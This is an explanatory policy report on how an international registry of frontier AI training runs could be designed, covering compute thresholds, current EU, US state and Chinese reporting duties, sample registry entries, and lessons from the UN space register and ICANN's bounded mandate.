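# Institutional models for an international registry of frontier AI training runs

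## Training runs, compute thresholds and existing reporting duties

An international registry of frontier AI training runs would be an official record of the largest computations that companies and states carry out to produce AI models. A single body would keep it under fixed rules and be accountable for its accuracy. No such registry exists, although several governments require developers to report some information about their most powerful models, and 2026 brought calls for an international body. In other fields, private or partly private organisations keep similar records or perform similarly narrow technical tasks, while public authorities supervise them to varying degrees. These organisations coordinate internet names and addresses, identify the parties to financial trades, test athletes for banned drugs, discipline securities brokers and certify that ships are seaworthy. How far these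 arrangements could serve for AI depends first on what a training run is and how much governments already know about the ones under way.

A training run is the computation that produces a model's parameters from data, or substantially changes them. The parameters are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In a new language model, they start at random values. Software then passes text through the model as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. It measures how badly the model predicted each next token and adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this over trillions of tokens, for weeks or months.

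Developers call this first stage pre-training. It produces a model that continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Developers then adjust the same parameters in post-training, which includes fine-tuning on a much smaller set of chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens behaviour that scores well. Post-training can take several rounds, some long after pre-training ends, and a round that substantially changes the parameters is itself a training run. A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale yet attempted.

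### Why regulators count compute

A regulator would most like to know what a model can do, but that becomes clear only after the model has been built and tested. A developer, however, knows approximately how much computation a large training run will use before the run begins, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. Computation also depends on equipment that outsiders can trace. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that the supply chain for AI chips is narrow and suited to monitoring. They caution that the size of a run is only sometimes a proxy for risk, and that international coordination may later have to cover post-training or inference (the running of a finished model) as well.

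The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of them in a run. For language models of the usual design, a standard approximation is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 reflects the work that each parameter causes for each token. Passing the token forward through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backward, to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, takes about twice as much, or 4. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

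C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is more than three times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in European Union law and a little over a third of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in American laws. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The developer would need to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

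Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware used. 16,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would finish the run in this example in about 65 days. A cloud provider that knows how many chips a customer used, and for how long, can therefore calculate an upper limit on the compute used in the customer's run without seeing the model.

The formula fits pre-training best. In reinforcement learning, the model generates a lot of text during its attempts, and the compute depends on the amount generated, which can't be read from the size of a fixed dataset. Some large models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so N must be the number in use. Two honest developers could arrive at somewhat different totals for similar projects. The difference hardly matters far above a threshold, but close to one it may decide whether a duty applies.

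### Who must tell which government what

The main reporting duties differ in what sets them off and in what they attach to.

| Rule | Compute threshold | What the duty attaches to | Who receives the information | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | 10^25 FLOP | The model | European Commission | A list of models, which the Commission must publish |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 | The training run, including a planned one | Department of Commerce | Nothing |
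| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 | The company, with reports on each model at release | Office of Emergency Services | Safety frameworks and release reports, on developers' own websites |
| New York RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) | 10^26 | The company for registration, the model for release reports | An office of the Department of Financial Services | A list of registered companies, and their frameworks and release reports |
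| China's measures on generative AI (in force since August 2023) | None | The service offered to the public | Cyberspace Administration of China | Lists of filed services |

The European duty has the earliest trigger of those now in force. The AI Act classes general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" as models with systemic risk. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Act presumes such capabilities in any model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of the moment when "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the consolidated text of July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 52*. The second of these triggers matters more. The developer in the example above would pass 10^25 FLOP a little more than a quarter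 of the way through its run, but it would know from its own plans before training began that it would pass the threshold. A notice sent only after training ends is therefore likely to be late.

The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The provider may add an argument that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands. If a provider sends no notice, the Commission can designate the model itself once it learns of it. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in this class and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Article 52 does not require providers to report the dates of a run, its location or the hardware used. The Act regulates products on the European market, so it would not normally cover a model that a company trains abroad and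 never offers in Europe.

For a time, the United States came closer to requiring reports on training runs themselves. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required companies to report ongoing or planned training above 10^26 operations to the federal government, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, traces California's 10^26 threshold to the order in *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*, and adds that very few models had reached that threshold when the bill was awaiting the governor's decision.

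Governor Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), it covers any developer that has trained a model above the threshold or has "initiated the training" of one, with further duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the compute count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original training. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and, some months later, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model crosses the 10^26 threshold halfway through the second run, even though neither run reaches it alone.

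A developer comes under the Californian law when it starts a large enough run, but it does not have to tell anyone that it has started. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four requirements: a published safety framework, a published report before the release of a new model, risk assessments sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reports of critical safety incidents. The framework describes the company's general practice, and the model report comes at the end of the process. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments, according to the legislative digest on CalMatters. These may arrive earlier, but they cover catastrophic risk rather than the run that produced the model. The threshold is open to revision, as the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*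 provides for a yearly recommendation from 2027 on whether the definition still fits.

### New York's register of companies

Of these American states, only New York has a registration duty in the ordinary sense. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same threshold and counting method as California. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, is in charge. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Companies must register by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect.

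Only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, have to register. Smaller developers above the compute threshold don't, but they must still publish release reports and report critical safety incidents, as the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* forbids large developers to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, in whole or in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. They must also pay a share of the office's costs. A large developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, can be penalized $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That is $365,000 a year, less than a tenth of one per cent of the revenue of the smallest company in the class. For violations of the Act's other filing and reporting duties, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1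 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one.

The disclosure statement must give the company's names, addresses, principal owners and three contact persons. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if ownership of a model changes or the information changes materially. DIGIT publishes a list of the companies that have filed, without the contact details. A company that files in January 2027 could begin several frontier runs in the following months without updating its statement.

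*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that national governments keep databases of frontier models, with entries due before public deployment. It suggested collecting eleven kinds of information, including basic information about the developer, the model's size, its training data, its hardware and the compute spent on training, retraining and post-training. New York's disclosure statement covers the first of these. The separate release report adds the model's intended uses and, for large developers, the results of their risk assessments. Neither document has to include training compute, even though the Act uses compute to determine which developers it covers.

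DIGIT could change this without a new statute. The New York State Senate's bill text lets the office prescribe the form of the disclosure statement and demand "all the information required by the office". It also authorises the office to consider additional reporting requirements that would serve safety and transparency. This wording gives DIGIT at least an arguable basis for demanding notice of each large run, though it is uncertain whether such a demand would survive a court challenge. The more sensitive filings would probably stay closed in any case, since the Act already exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from the state's freedom-of-information law.

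Illinois will join these two states at the start of 2027, when its SB 315 takes effect with broadly similar requirements and the addition of independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The same account says companies must report an incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, so a company active in both states faces two deadlines for the same incident.

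China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, cover services that companies offer to the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which publishes lists of the services on file. This duty does not depend on the size of the training run. A small model behind a popular chatbot can require a filing, and a laboratory does not have to file for a very large model that it keeps for its own research.

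### What the separate files leave out

A company with revenue of several billion dollars might start a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2027 and let only its own staff use the finished model until the autumn. If it plans to sell the model in Europe, the Commission should hear of the run within two weeks of the company learning that the total will pass 10^25 FLOP. California would receive no notice of the run, though it might receive a summary of the risks of using the model internally. New York would already have the company on its public list, and DIGIT would get similar summaries every three months unless it agreed to another schedule. China would have no file unless the company launched a service there. By the autumn, three public offices could hold papers about the same model, with no common reference number linking them. If an equally large run took place in a country with no such law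 and the model stayed there, none of these offices would have a record of it.

These duties are national or regional, and no body combines the resulting records. The New York Act lets DIGIT forward incident reports and risk summaries to other governmental entities at its discretion, but those documents fall far short of a shared record of who is training what. McKernon and colleagues wanted national registries to follow international standards so that they could work together. The existing rules make that hard because an entry covers a model in the EU, a company in New York and a service in China. Only one of these rules required reporting by training run, and it lapsed in January 2025.

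## What it means to register a training run

Registering a training run means entering certain facts about it in an official record. The registrant supplies the facts. The registrar checks that the form is complete, gives the run a number and makes sure that later changes are added to the record. The registrar must accept any filing that meets the entry rules, whatever its staff think of the run. Governments also use several related procedures, and a law described as a registration scheme may include any of them.

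Suppose a company plans to begin a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 February 2027. Under a duty of notification, it writes to a ministry in January to announce the run, and the ministry only has to file the letter. Under a duty of registration, a registrar gives the run a number and records it in a list with fixed fields, and the company must correct the entry if its plans change. Officials can then count the year's runs or trace a later model back to this run. Neither duty gives anyone the power to stop the run.

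Licensing does give that power. The company would have to apply before February and wait while an authority decided whether it met certain conditions, such as secure storage for the model's parameters. The authority could refuse, or withdraw the licence in March with the run half finished. In certification, an examiner compares the finished model or the company's safety procedures with a published standard and attests that they meet it. In an inspection, officials visit the data centre or read its logs to check whether the company used the number of chips it declared.

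Legislators can combine these procedures or keep them separate. Under the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, companies register every substance they make or import above one tonne a year, as McKernon and colleagues describe, but they need special authorisation only for substances of high concern. The US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins adds inspections and background checks to registration. A registry of training runs could therefore remain only a registry, or a legislature could later add a licence requirement without changing the form companies fill in.

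### Entries that record facts and entries that create rights

An entry in a register may only record a fact, or it may change someone's legal rights. A register of births records when someone was born, and the person would be the same age without it. In many countries, the buyer of a house becomes its legal owner only when the land registry enters the sale. International law has both kinds of register.

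The United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, which opened for signature in January 1975, requires registration at two levels. A state that launches an object into orbit enters it in a national registry, whose contents the state decides. It then sends the UN Secretary-General the following information "as soon as practicable": the launching state or states, a designator or registration number, the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the object's general function. Anyone may read the UN's register. The convention gives the Secretary-General no power to refuse an entry or judge the merits of the launch.

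The UN's copy only records facts, but the national entry has a legal effect. Orbital Radar's glossary entry *Registration Convention (1975)* explains that the state of registry keeps jurisdiction and control over the object under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. States that launch a satellite together must therefore agree which of them will register it. A separate convention makes launching states liable for damage whether or not the satellite is registered. Similarly, a company's legal responsibility for a model should not depend on whether it registered the training run.

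The space register is incomplete even though states that have joined the convention must register their space objects. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) counted 15,550 registered satellites in 2023 out of almost 17,000 launched, or more than 91 per cent. UNOOSA's web page *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, from July 2025, puts the share at about 88 per cent for a wider group that includes probes, landers and parts of space stations. Lala (2008), in *Registration of geostationary satellites by the United Nations*, found that about 15 per cent of the geostationary satellites launched by the end of 2007 were missing from the register, mainly those of commercial operators and of states outside the convention.

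These percentages can be calculated only because outsiders can see launches and track objects in orbit. The convention calls on states with tracking facilities to help identify an object that has caused damage. Nobody has a comparable count of all large training runs, so the operators of a registry with 40 entries could not tell whether it had recorded nearly all of them or half. They would need another source, such as records of chips and data centres, to estimate what was missing.

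Registering a radio frequency has much stronger effects. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, keeps the Master International Frequency Register. When a government assigns a frequency to a station, such as a satellite, it can notify the ITU, which examines whether the assignment conforms to the international Radio Regulations. If it does, the recorded assignment has a right to international recognition, and other governments must take it into account when they make their own assignments, to avoid harmful interference. A government that wants this protection has a good reason to file and to be accurate.

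The same register can also include entries without that protection. Under the ITU's rules, a government can ask the ITU to record certain non-conforming assignments for information. A training-run registry could similarly distinguish entries that only report a run from entries that also carry a benefit.

The benefit of registering a training run is less obvious. Registration can protect a radio station from others on the same frequency, but training runs don't interfere with each other. One realistic benefit is mutual recognition, which McKernon and colleagues suggest for national registries: a filing in one country would satisfy the reporting duty in another. Another is access to chips or cloud services, if suppliers had to turn away unregistered customers. A register that only records facts can start with few resources, but one that offers either benefit would also need grounds for refusing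 an entry, staff to examine doubtful filings and a way for companies to appeal.

### Who files, when, and what the entry contains

A developer based in one country may rent chips from a cloud provider based in a second, in a data centre in a third. Space launches can also involve several countries. The United Nations convention on registering space objects counts as a launching state any state that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If several states qualify, they choose one to register the object. For training runs, the simplest equivalent is to make the developer the registrant and ask the compute provider for a short confirmation of the chips and dates. The registry would then have one entry per run and a second filing to check it against. If states were the registrants, as they are for satellites, companies would file with their own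 governments, which would pass the entries on but could withhold runs they considered secret.

When developers should register is more contentious. McKernon and colleagues considered registration during development but chose registration before public deployment. They argue that a developer can't report a model's capabilities or final training compute at the outset, and that many models never reach the public. OpenAI, for example, published GPT-3 as a family of eight models that later grew to at least fifty, only some of which it released. They concede, however, that a model can do harm before deployment if its developer loses control of it in testing or someone steals its parameters. They also note that US drug developers must register before clinical trials begin, and that nuclear facilities must register from the design phase. In the long term, they want regulators to have information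 about models under development as well.

Most of this objection disappears if the entry has stages. The company files its plan before the run, amends it if the plan changes substantially, and files the actual figures at the end. It doesn't have to predict anything that it hasn't already had to decide in order to reserve its chips. An entry for the run of February 2027 might look like this:

| Field | Opening entry, 15 January 2027 | Closing entry, 1 June 2027 | Who can read it |
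|---|---|---|---|
| Run number | 2027-014 | No change | Everyone |
| Developer | Legal name, company number, country | No change | Everyone |
| Status | Planned | Completed; model in internal use | Everyone |
| Earlier run that it builds on | None | No change | Everyone |
| Dates of training | 1 February to 9 May | 1 February to 14 May | Governments |
| Training compute | 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, of which 8 × 10^24 repeated after failures | Governments; the public sees "above 10^26" |
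| Parameters in use per token | 8 × 10^11 | No change | Governments |
| Training tokens | 4.2 × 10^13 | No change | Governments |
| Types of data | Text, computer code, images | No change | Governments |
| Chips | 60,000, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second | No change | Governments |
| Compute provider and country of data centre | Names | No change | Governments |
| Emergency contact | Name and telephone number | No change | Governments |

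A registrar can check the figures against each other without seeing the model. Six times the parameters times the tokens gives 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and the declared chips would need about 97 days to perform that many operations. If the company had declared the same chips and dates but only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the registrar could ask what the chips were doing for the other three-quarters of the time. When the company does a large round of reinforcement learning in July, that run receives its own number, and its entry includes a reference to 2027-014 so officials can add up the model's total compute.

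Several fields follow the advice of McKernon and colleagues, who would accept an error of 10 per cent in the compute figure and 5 per cent in the token count. For this run, 10 per cent is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the compute that brings a whole model under the European rules.

They would leave out detailed information on hardware, because a list of sites could guide saboteurs or hackers and because companies would resist supplying it. The sample entry therefore gives the country of the data centre but not its address. They want entries to include the total computing capacity of the clusters, the name of any cloud provider and, less firmly, the number and type of chips.

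Their registry would also be almost entirely closed to the public. Approved officials could read the entries, and everyone else could check only whether a developer had registered a particular model. They fear that publishing a model's size and the compute used to train it, which is commercially valuable information, could encourage companies to race one another. The space register is fully open, but it requires little information that a rival could use. The sample entry falls between the two because it lets outsiders count the runs and see who carried them out.

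### What proposals want a register for

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, proposed national registries for models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Its authors observed that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the data. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry at first.

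They expected most developers who complied to be harmless. Part of the benefit would come from those who did not comply, since their evasion would give the authorities a reason to investigate them. This works only if the authorities learn about unregistered models in some other way, because the register does not list them.

The commentary also proposes rules that would make registration resemble licensing. It would ban anyone from deploying or using an unregistered model, and its penalties for inadequate or deceptive disclosure include removal from the register. An official could therefore take a model off the market. This power is narrower than a licensing authority's because it depends on whether the disclosure is adequate and honest, not on whether the model is safe, but a company with millions of customers would feel much the same threat.

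The following year, Hadfield was one of the authors who developed the idea into the detailed design of McKernon and colleagues. They give a registry four purposes: to let governments monitor the technology, to show them which models existing rules cover, to help them write new rules, and to build expertise in the public service. A model would qualify if it met any one of several conditions:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute
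- at least 10^14 training tokens
- at least 10^12 parameters active while the model runs
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the model was trained mainly on data from a listed high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyber-attacks, or had shown that it made dangerous work in one easier

Developers could group similar models in a family and file in full only when a new version exceeded the most capable earlier one by a set margin, such as 20 per cent. They would confirm or update their entries twice a year. Business customers would have to check that the models they used were registered. Developers that failed to file would face fines linked to their turnover.

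The design excludes licences and mandatory standards. The authors argue that both work well in mature industries, but that nobody yet knows how to test an AI model's safety reliably, so a licensing authority would be enforcing rules whose effects it did not understand. They also deny that the registry is a first step towards excessive regulation, but their list of later uses includes licences, tiered access to models, compulsory off-switches and, in extreme cases, pauses in development. That list gives developers reason to be wary, and a written limit on the registrar's powers would reassure them more than a statement of good intentions.

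Two of their recommendations conflict with an international registry run by a private or hybrid operator. They want national registries because only states can readily fine companies and enforce a ban on unregistered models. They also want governments to run these registries with little outsourcing. They cite two cases as warnings: credit-rating agencies, whose ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and Boeing, which certified parts of its own aircraft for the US aviation regulator.

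The argument about enforcement is sound, but it doesn't rule out a central record. Under space law, states keep jurisdiction but still report basic facts to one register, and McKernon and colleagues themselves imagine that countries might eventually adopt a common one. The examples of outsourcing are less persuasive. Rating agencies and Boeing judged whether something was safe or sound, and had money at stake. A registrar that records dates and quantities makes fewer such judgements, although it will make more if registration comes to confer rights. McKernon and colleagues also want to keep the work in government because officials learn how the technology is changing by handling the filings, which is a reason that applies to even the simplest registry.

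A register would be harder to run if states used it to enforce limits on training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for treaties that would regulate models above a compute threshold. The thresholds range from 10^21 FLOP, in a proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25 in one by the campaign group PauseAI. Some proposals reserve larger runs for a joint international laboratory, and one by Tolga Bilge would prohibit development above 2.5 × 10^25. The run in the sample entry is eight times larger than that limit. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which national AI safety institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable.

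The threshold would determine how many projects such a treaty's register had to cover. One chip of the type in the sample entry performs 10^21 operations in about 29 days, so a threshold at that level would cover a vast number of small projects. At 10^25, which would take the same chip almost 800 years, only organisations with thousands of chips would have to file.

Limits also change companies' reasons for filing. When a register only records facts, an honest entry does a company little harm. Under a ceiling, a company that honestly registered a run above it would be admitting a violation, so nobody would do so. The register would fill with lawful runs, and the authority would have to find the others by different means. Opening entries would also be essential, because the authority can't prevent a run that it first learns about from a closing report.

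### Registering companies instead of runs

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should apply to large AI developers, whatever models they train. They first argue that training compute is a weak measure of danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. It outperformed other frontier models in mathematics and coding, and improved further with more computation per answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models in both subjects, and almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP in training.

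Training compute is also difficult to define. The count might include compute used to generate synthetic training data, repeat work after a failure, or test techniques that bring no improvement. US states could adopt different definitions, so the same model could be covered by the law in one state but not in another. Companies would have an incentive to choose the counting method that kept them below the threshold. A duty to report each "new model" raises a similar difficulty, because developers constantly adjust and combine existing models.

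Other dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign state might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A developer might also own a highly capable model that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker one that has it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate any developer that spent more than, for example, $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so legislators would have to revise this test less often than one based on models, and it wouldn't cover start-ups. If a company divided its spending among subsidiaries to avoid the threshold, courts could use existing doctrines to treat the group as one company.

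Much of this argument concerns which developers a law should cover, which is a separate choice from what they should record. A law could select companies partly by their size, as California and New York do, and require each of them to register its runs. o1 is a smaller problem for such a register than for a safety rule, because an entry records how much compute a run used, not how dangerous the model is. The register would still miss a small but capable model such as o1-mini if it included only the largest runs. It also wouldn't address theft or sabotage, which need their own rules.

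The difficulty of counting compute weighs against a register of runs. The registrar would have to publish counting rules and revise them as methods changed. It could make these rules matter less by asking for disputed amounts separately, as the sample entry does with repeated work, so that each government could include or exclude them under its own law. Defining a new model is less of a problem here, because a run occupies particular chips between particular dates and so is easier to delimit than a model that its developer adjusts every few weeks.

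A register of runs can also cover developers that a spending test misses. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the planned run in the sample entry would cost about $280 million. A company that spent little on other research could train a model of that size and stay far below the $1 billion threshold. Legislators could lower the threshold, but it would then also cover firms that spend as much on many small projects. Officials can also compare a register of runs with the records of data centres and chip sellers, while a total for research spending has no such physical counterpart.

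Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for this. They include training among the activities a large developer might have to disclose, and they accept a law triggered by a single run above 10^26 FLOP as a sensible intermediate step. If regulators asked for the training disclosures in a standard form, with dates and amounts of compute, they would have the beginnings of a register of runs.

Training runs would be harder to register if models come to learn continuously while people use them. Training would no longer have a clear end, so there would be no date for a closing entry. The registrar would then have to ask each developer how much compute it had used on each model over a fixed period, such as three months, and the natural unit of the record would become the company rather than the training run.

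## Limiting the mandate: the example of internet identifiers

Developers who fear that a register of training runs will grow into a licensing system would want it to have a bounded mandate, which is a written limit on the subjects a body may deal with and the powers it may use. Drafters can write one in four ways, and most mandates combine several.

A limit by subject restricts what the body may deal with. A registry's founding document might cover only training runs above a compute threshold, so its staff would have no say in how a company sells the finished model. A limit by function restricts what the body may do, for example to receiving, numbering and correcting filings and publishing a list of them. Without a limit by function, a body responsible for "training runs" could reasonably start writing safety standards for them.

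A list of forbidden powers guards against broad readings of the permitted ones. A registrar with a duty to keep accurate entries might conclude that it has to inspect data centres, unless its mandate rules out inspection. A limit on data use could allow governments to use the entries to count runs and trace models, but not to assess taxes or help a domestic competitor. Governments would have to agree to this limit themselves, since an operator can't control a file after sending it to a ministry.

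The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit company in California, coordinates the names and numbers that computers use to find each other online. It works under written limits on its subject matter, functions and powers. The United States government oversaw it for 18 years and then withdrew, so its history is also evidence of how well such limits hold.

### What the internet's registries record

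Computers need numerical addresses to reach the websites that people look up by name. When someone enters www.example.org and their internet provider has no stored answer, the provider's software queries a root server to find which servers handle .org. It then queries one of those to find which server is responsible for example.org, and gets the address from that server. The process starts from the root zone, a file that lists every top-level domain, such as .org or .fr, and the servers responsible for it. If two organisations ran separate versions of .org, the same name could lead to different sites.

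The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) is the name for the functions that keep these identifiers unique. IANA's *Governance* divides them into three areas, each with its own source of policy:

| Area | What an entry records | Who makes the policy | Agreement behind the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names | Who runs a top-level domain, and on which servers | The naming community, through ICANN | Contract between ICANN and its operating company |
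| Number resources | Which regional registry holds a block of addresses | The numbering community, through five Regional Internet Registries | Service level agreement between ICANN and the regional registries |
| Protocol parameters | What a code means, for example that port 443 is for encrypted web traffic | The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers | Memorandum of understanding between ICANN and the IETF |

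ICANN's operating company, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), keeps the records in all three areas. When a new protocol needs a code, the IETF sets the rule for assigning it. PTI's staff check the request against that rule and enter the code, but they don't decide whether the protocol is a good idea. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) points out that governments have no formal role in the IETF. Private parties therefore make the policy in this area as well as carry it out.

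ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) define its mission by both subject and function. ICANN coordinates the names in the root zone and policy for certain domains below it, allocates numbers "at the top-most level", and provides the registries that standards bodies request. It may not act outside this mission. It may not regulate services that use the identifiers, or the content those services carry, except as the mission expressly allows. The bylaws also state that no government has given it regulatory authority, and they bar it from competing with the registries and registrars its policies affect. If a site at example.org publishes a libel, a court may deal with the publisher, but ICANN's mission does not include judging the article.

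The registries are public, so the mission contains no detailed limits on how their data can be used. A training-run registry with confidential fields would need its own limits.

ICANN adopted explicit limits on its mandate some time after it was founded. An earlier text among ICANN's *Governance Documents* simply described its mission as coordinating the identifiers "at the overall level". ICANNWiki's *ICANN Bylaws* dates the prohibitions on acting outside the mission and on regulating content to October 2016, the month the US government gave up its role.

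### How the US government gave up its role

Until 2016, ICANN performed the IANA functions under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. *The IANA Stewardship Transition and the Vanishing Counterparty*, published by the technology site BTW Media, explains that the contract allowed NTIA to inspect ICANN's performance, change the requirements for the next contract, decline to renew, hold a competition for a new operator, and require ICANN to help with the handover. NTIA also had to authorise each change to the root zone before Verisign, the American company that maintains the file, could make it. NTIA decided whether ICANN kept the work, a power no other government had, though it didn't write all the policies.

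NTIA announced in March 2014 that it would hand over this role, according to the recitals of ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016). The communities responsible for names, numbers and protocols each drafted a proposal for what should follow, and a coordinating group combined the three in October 2015. By then, NTIA had announced that it would extend the contract to 30 September 2016, according to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*. NTIA's *Update on the IANA Transition* (2016) reports that the agency found in June 2016 that the plan met its criteria.

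ICANN and Verisign also ran a second root zone system alongside the real one for 90 days to check that they could produce the file reliably without the government's approval. ICANN reported on 22 August that the test had succeeded. NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016) describes the removal of this approval as the only technical operational change. Opponents asked a federal court in Galveston, Texas, to intervene, but NTIA's *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016) reports that the court refused. The contract expired on 1 October. On 20 October NTIA released Verisign from the duty to seek its authorisation, and by 24 October a direct agreement between ICANN and Verisign was in effect.

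Three arrangements replaced the government contract: a separate operating company, community powers over ICANN's board, and a stronger independent review process.

ICANN created the operating company, PTI, in August 2016. The naming community wanted to keep the recording work separate from ICANN's policy work, so that another operator could take it over if PTI failed to perform. The separation is limited, because ICANN is PTI's only member and, according to a presentation by ICANN (2022), provides all of its funding, along with shared legal, technical and personnel services. ICANN's nominating committee also selects two of PTI's five directors. BTW Media describes PTI as legally distinct but subordinate. A parent company is unlikely to be a demanding customer of its own subsidiary, so oversight depends heavily on a committee of PTI's direct customers that monitors its work, and on periodic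 reviews that can lead to a new operator.

The community acts through a body called the Empowered Community. Its five participants are the groups for addresses, country-code domains and generic domains, and the committees representing individual users and governments. It formally appoints every director except ICANN's president, and it can remove those directors individually or all at once. It can reject budgets, strategic plans and ordinary changes to the bylaws. It must approve any change to the fundamental bylaws, which include the mission, and it can enforce its rights in court.

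Using these powers takes broad agreement. Recalling the board requires four participants in favour and no more than one against, according to BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member*. Most petitions need a second supporter to reach a final vote. In June 2025 the users' committee challenged the postponement of a review of ICANN's accountability, and no other group joined it. A petition against a bylaw amendment failed in the same way in June 2026. These failures show that one worried group can't use the powers alone, whereas the US government could act alone when it held the contract. They don't prove that the powers are ineffective, because the other groups may have disagreed with the petitions.

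Through independent review, anyone directly harmed by an alleged breach of ICANN's bylaws can challenge it before an outside panel. Exceeding ICANN's mission counts as a breach. The bylaws describe the panel's decisions as binding and enforceable in court, but they exclude disputes about internet numbers, protocol parameters and the delegation of country-code domains from review.

### When technical decisions became political

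In 2012 ICANN invited applications for new top-level domains. DotConnectAfrica, led by the entrepreneur Sophia Bekele, applied for .africa, as did a South African registry operator backed by the African Union. Adding either to the root zone would have taken a few lines in a file, but no technical rule could determine which of them should represent Africa online. ICANN therefore required applicants for regional names to show the support of at least 60 per cent of the region's governments.

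ICANN's committee of governments advised against DotConnectAfrica's application to run the .africa domain in 2013, and the board stopped processing it. In 2015 an independent panel found that the board had breached ICANN's own rules. ICANN reopened the application, rejected it for lack of government support, and gave the domain to the other applicant in 2017.

Bekele gives the losing side's account in *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, published on CircleID. She alleges that the case uncovered misconduct by ICANN's staff, but says no court heard that evidence at trial. Her company had told the panel that it had no other forum, and the court held that it couldn't then contradict that by suing. She adds that another applicant won its review and $235,000 in fees but still didn't get the domains it wanted. Charles Mok, the internet governance scholar she was criticising, accepted her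 examples in his reply but denied proposing ICANN as a model for AI.

Her allegations of misconduct remain one party's account, but the outcome shows that a successful review may change little. The panel had to decide whether ICANN had followed its rules, not who deserved .africa, so an applicant could win the review and still lose the domain. A company that complained about a training-run registrar could end up in the same position unless the review body had the power to correct an entry or reverse a refusal.

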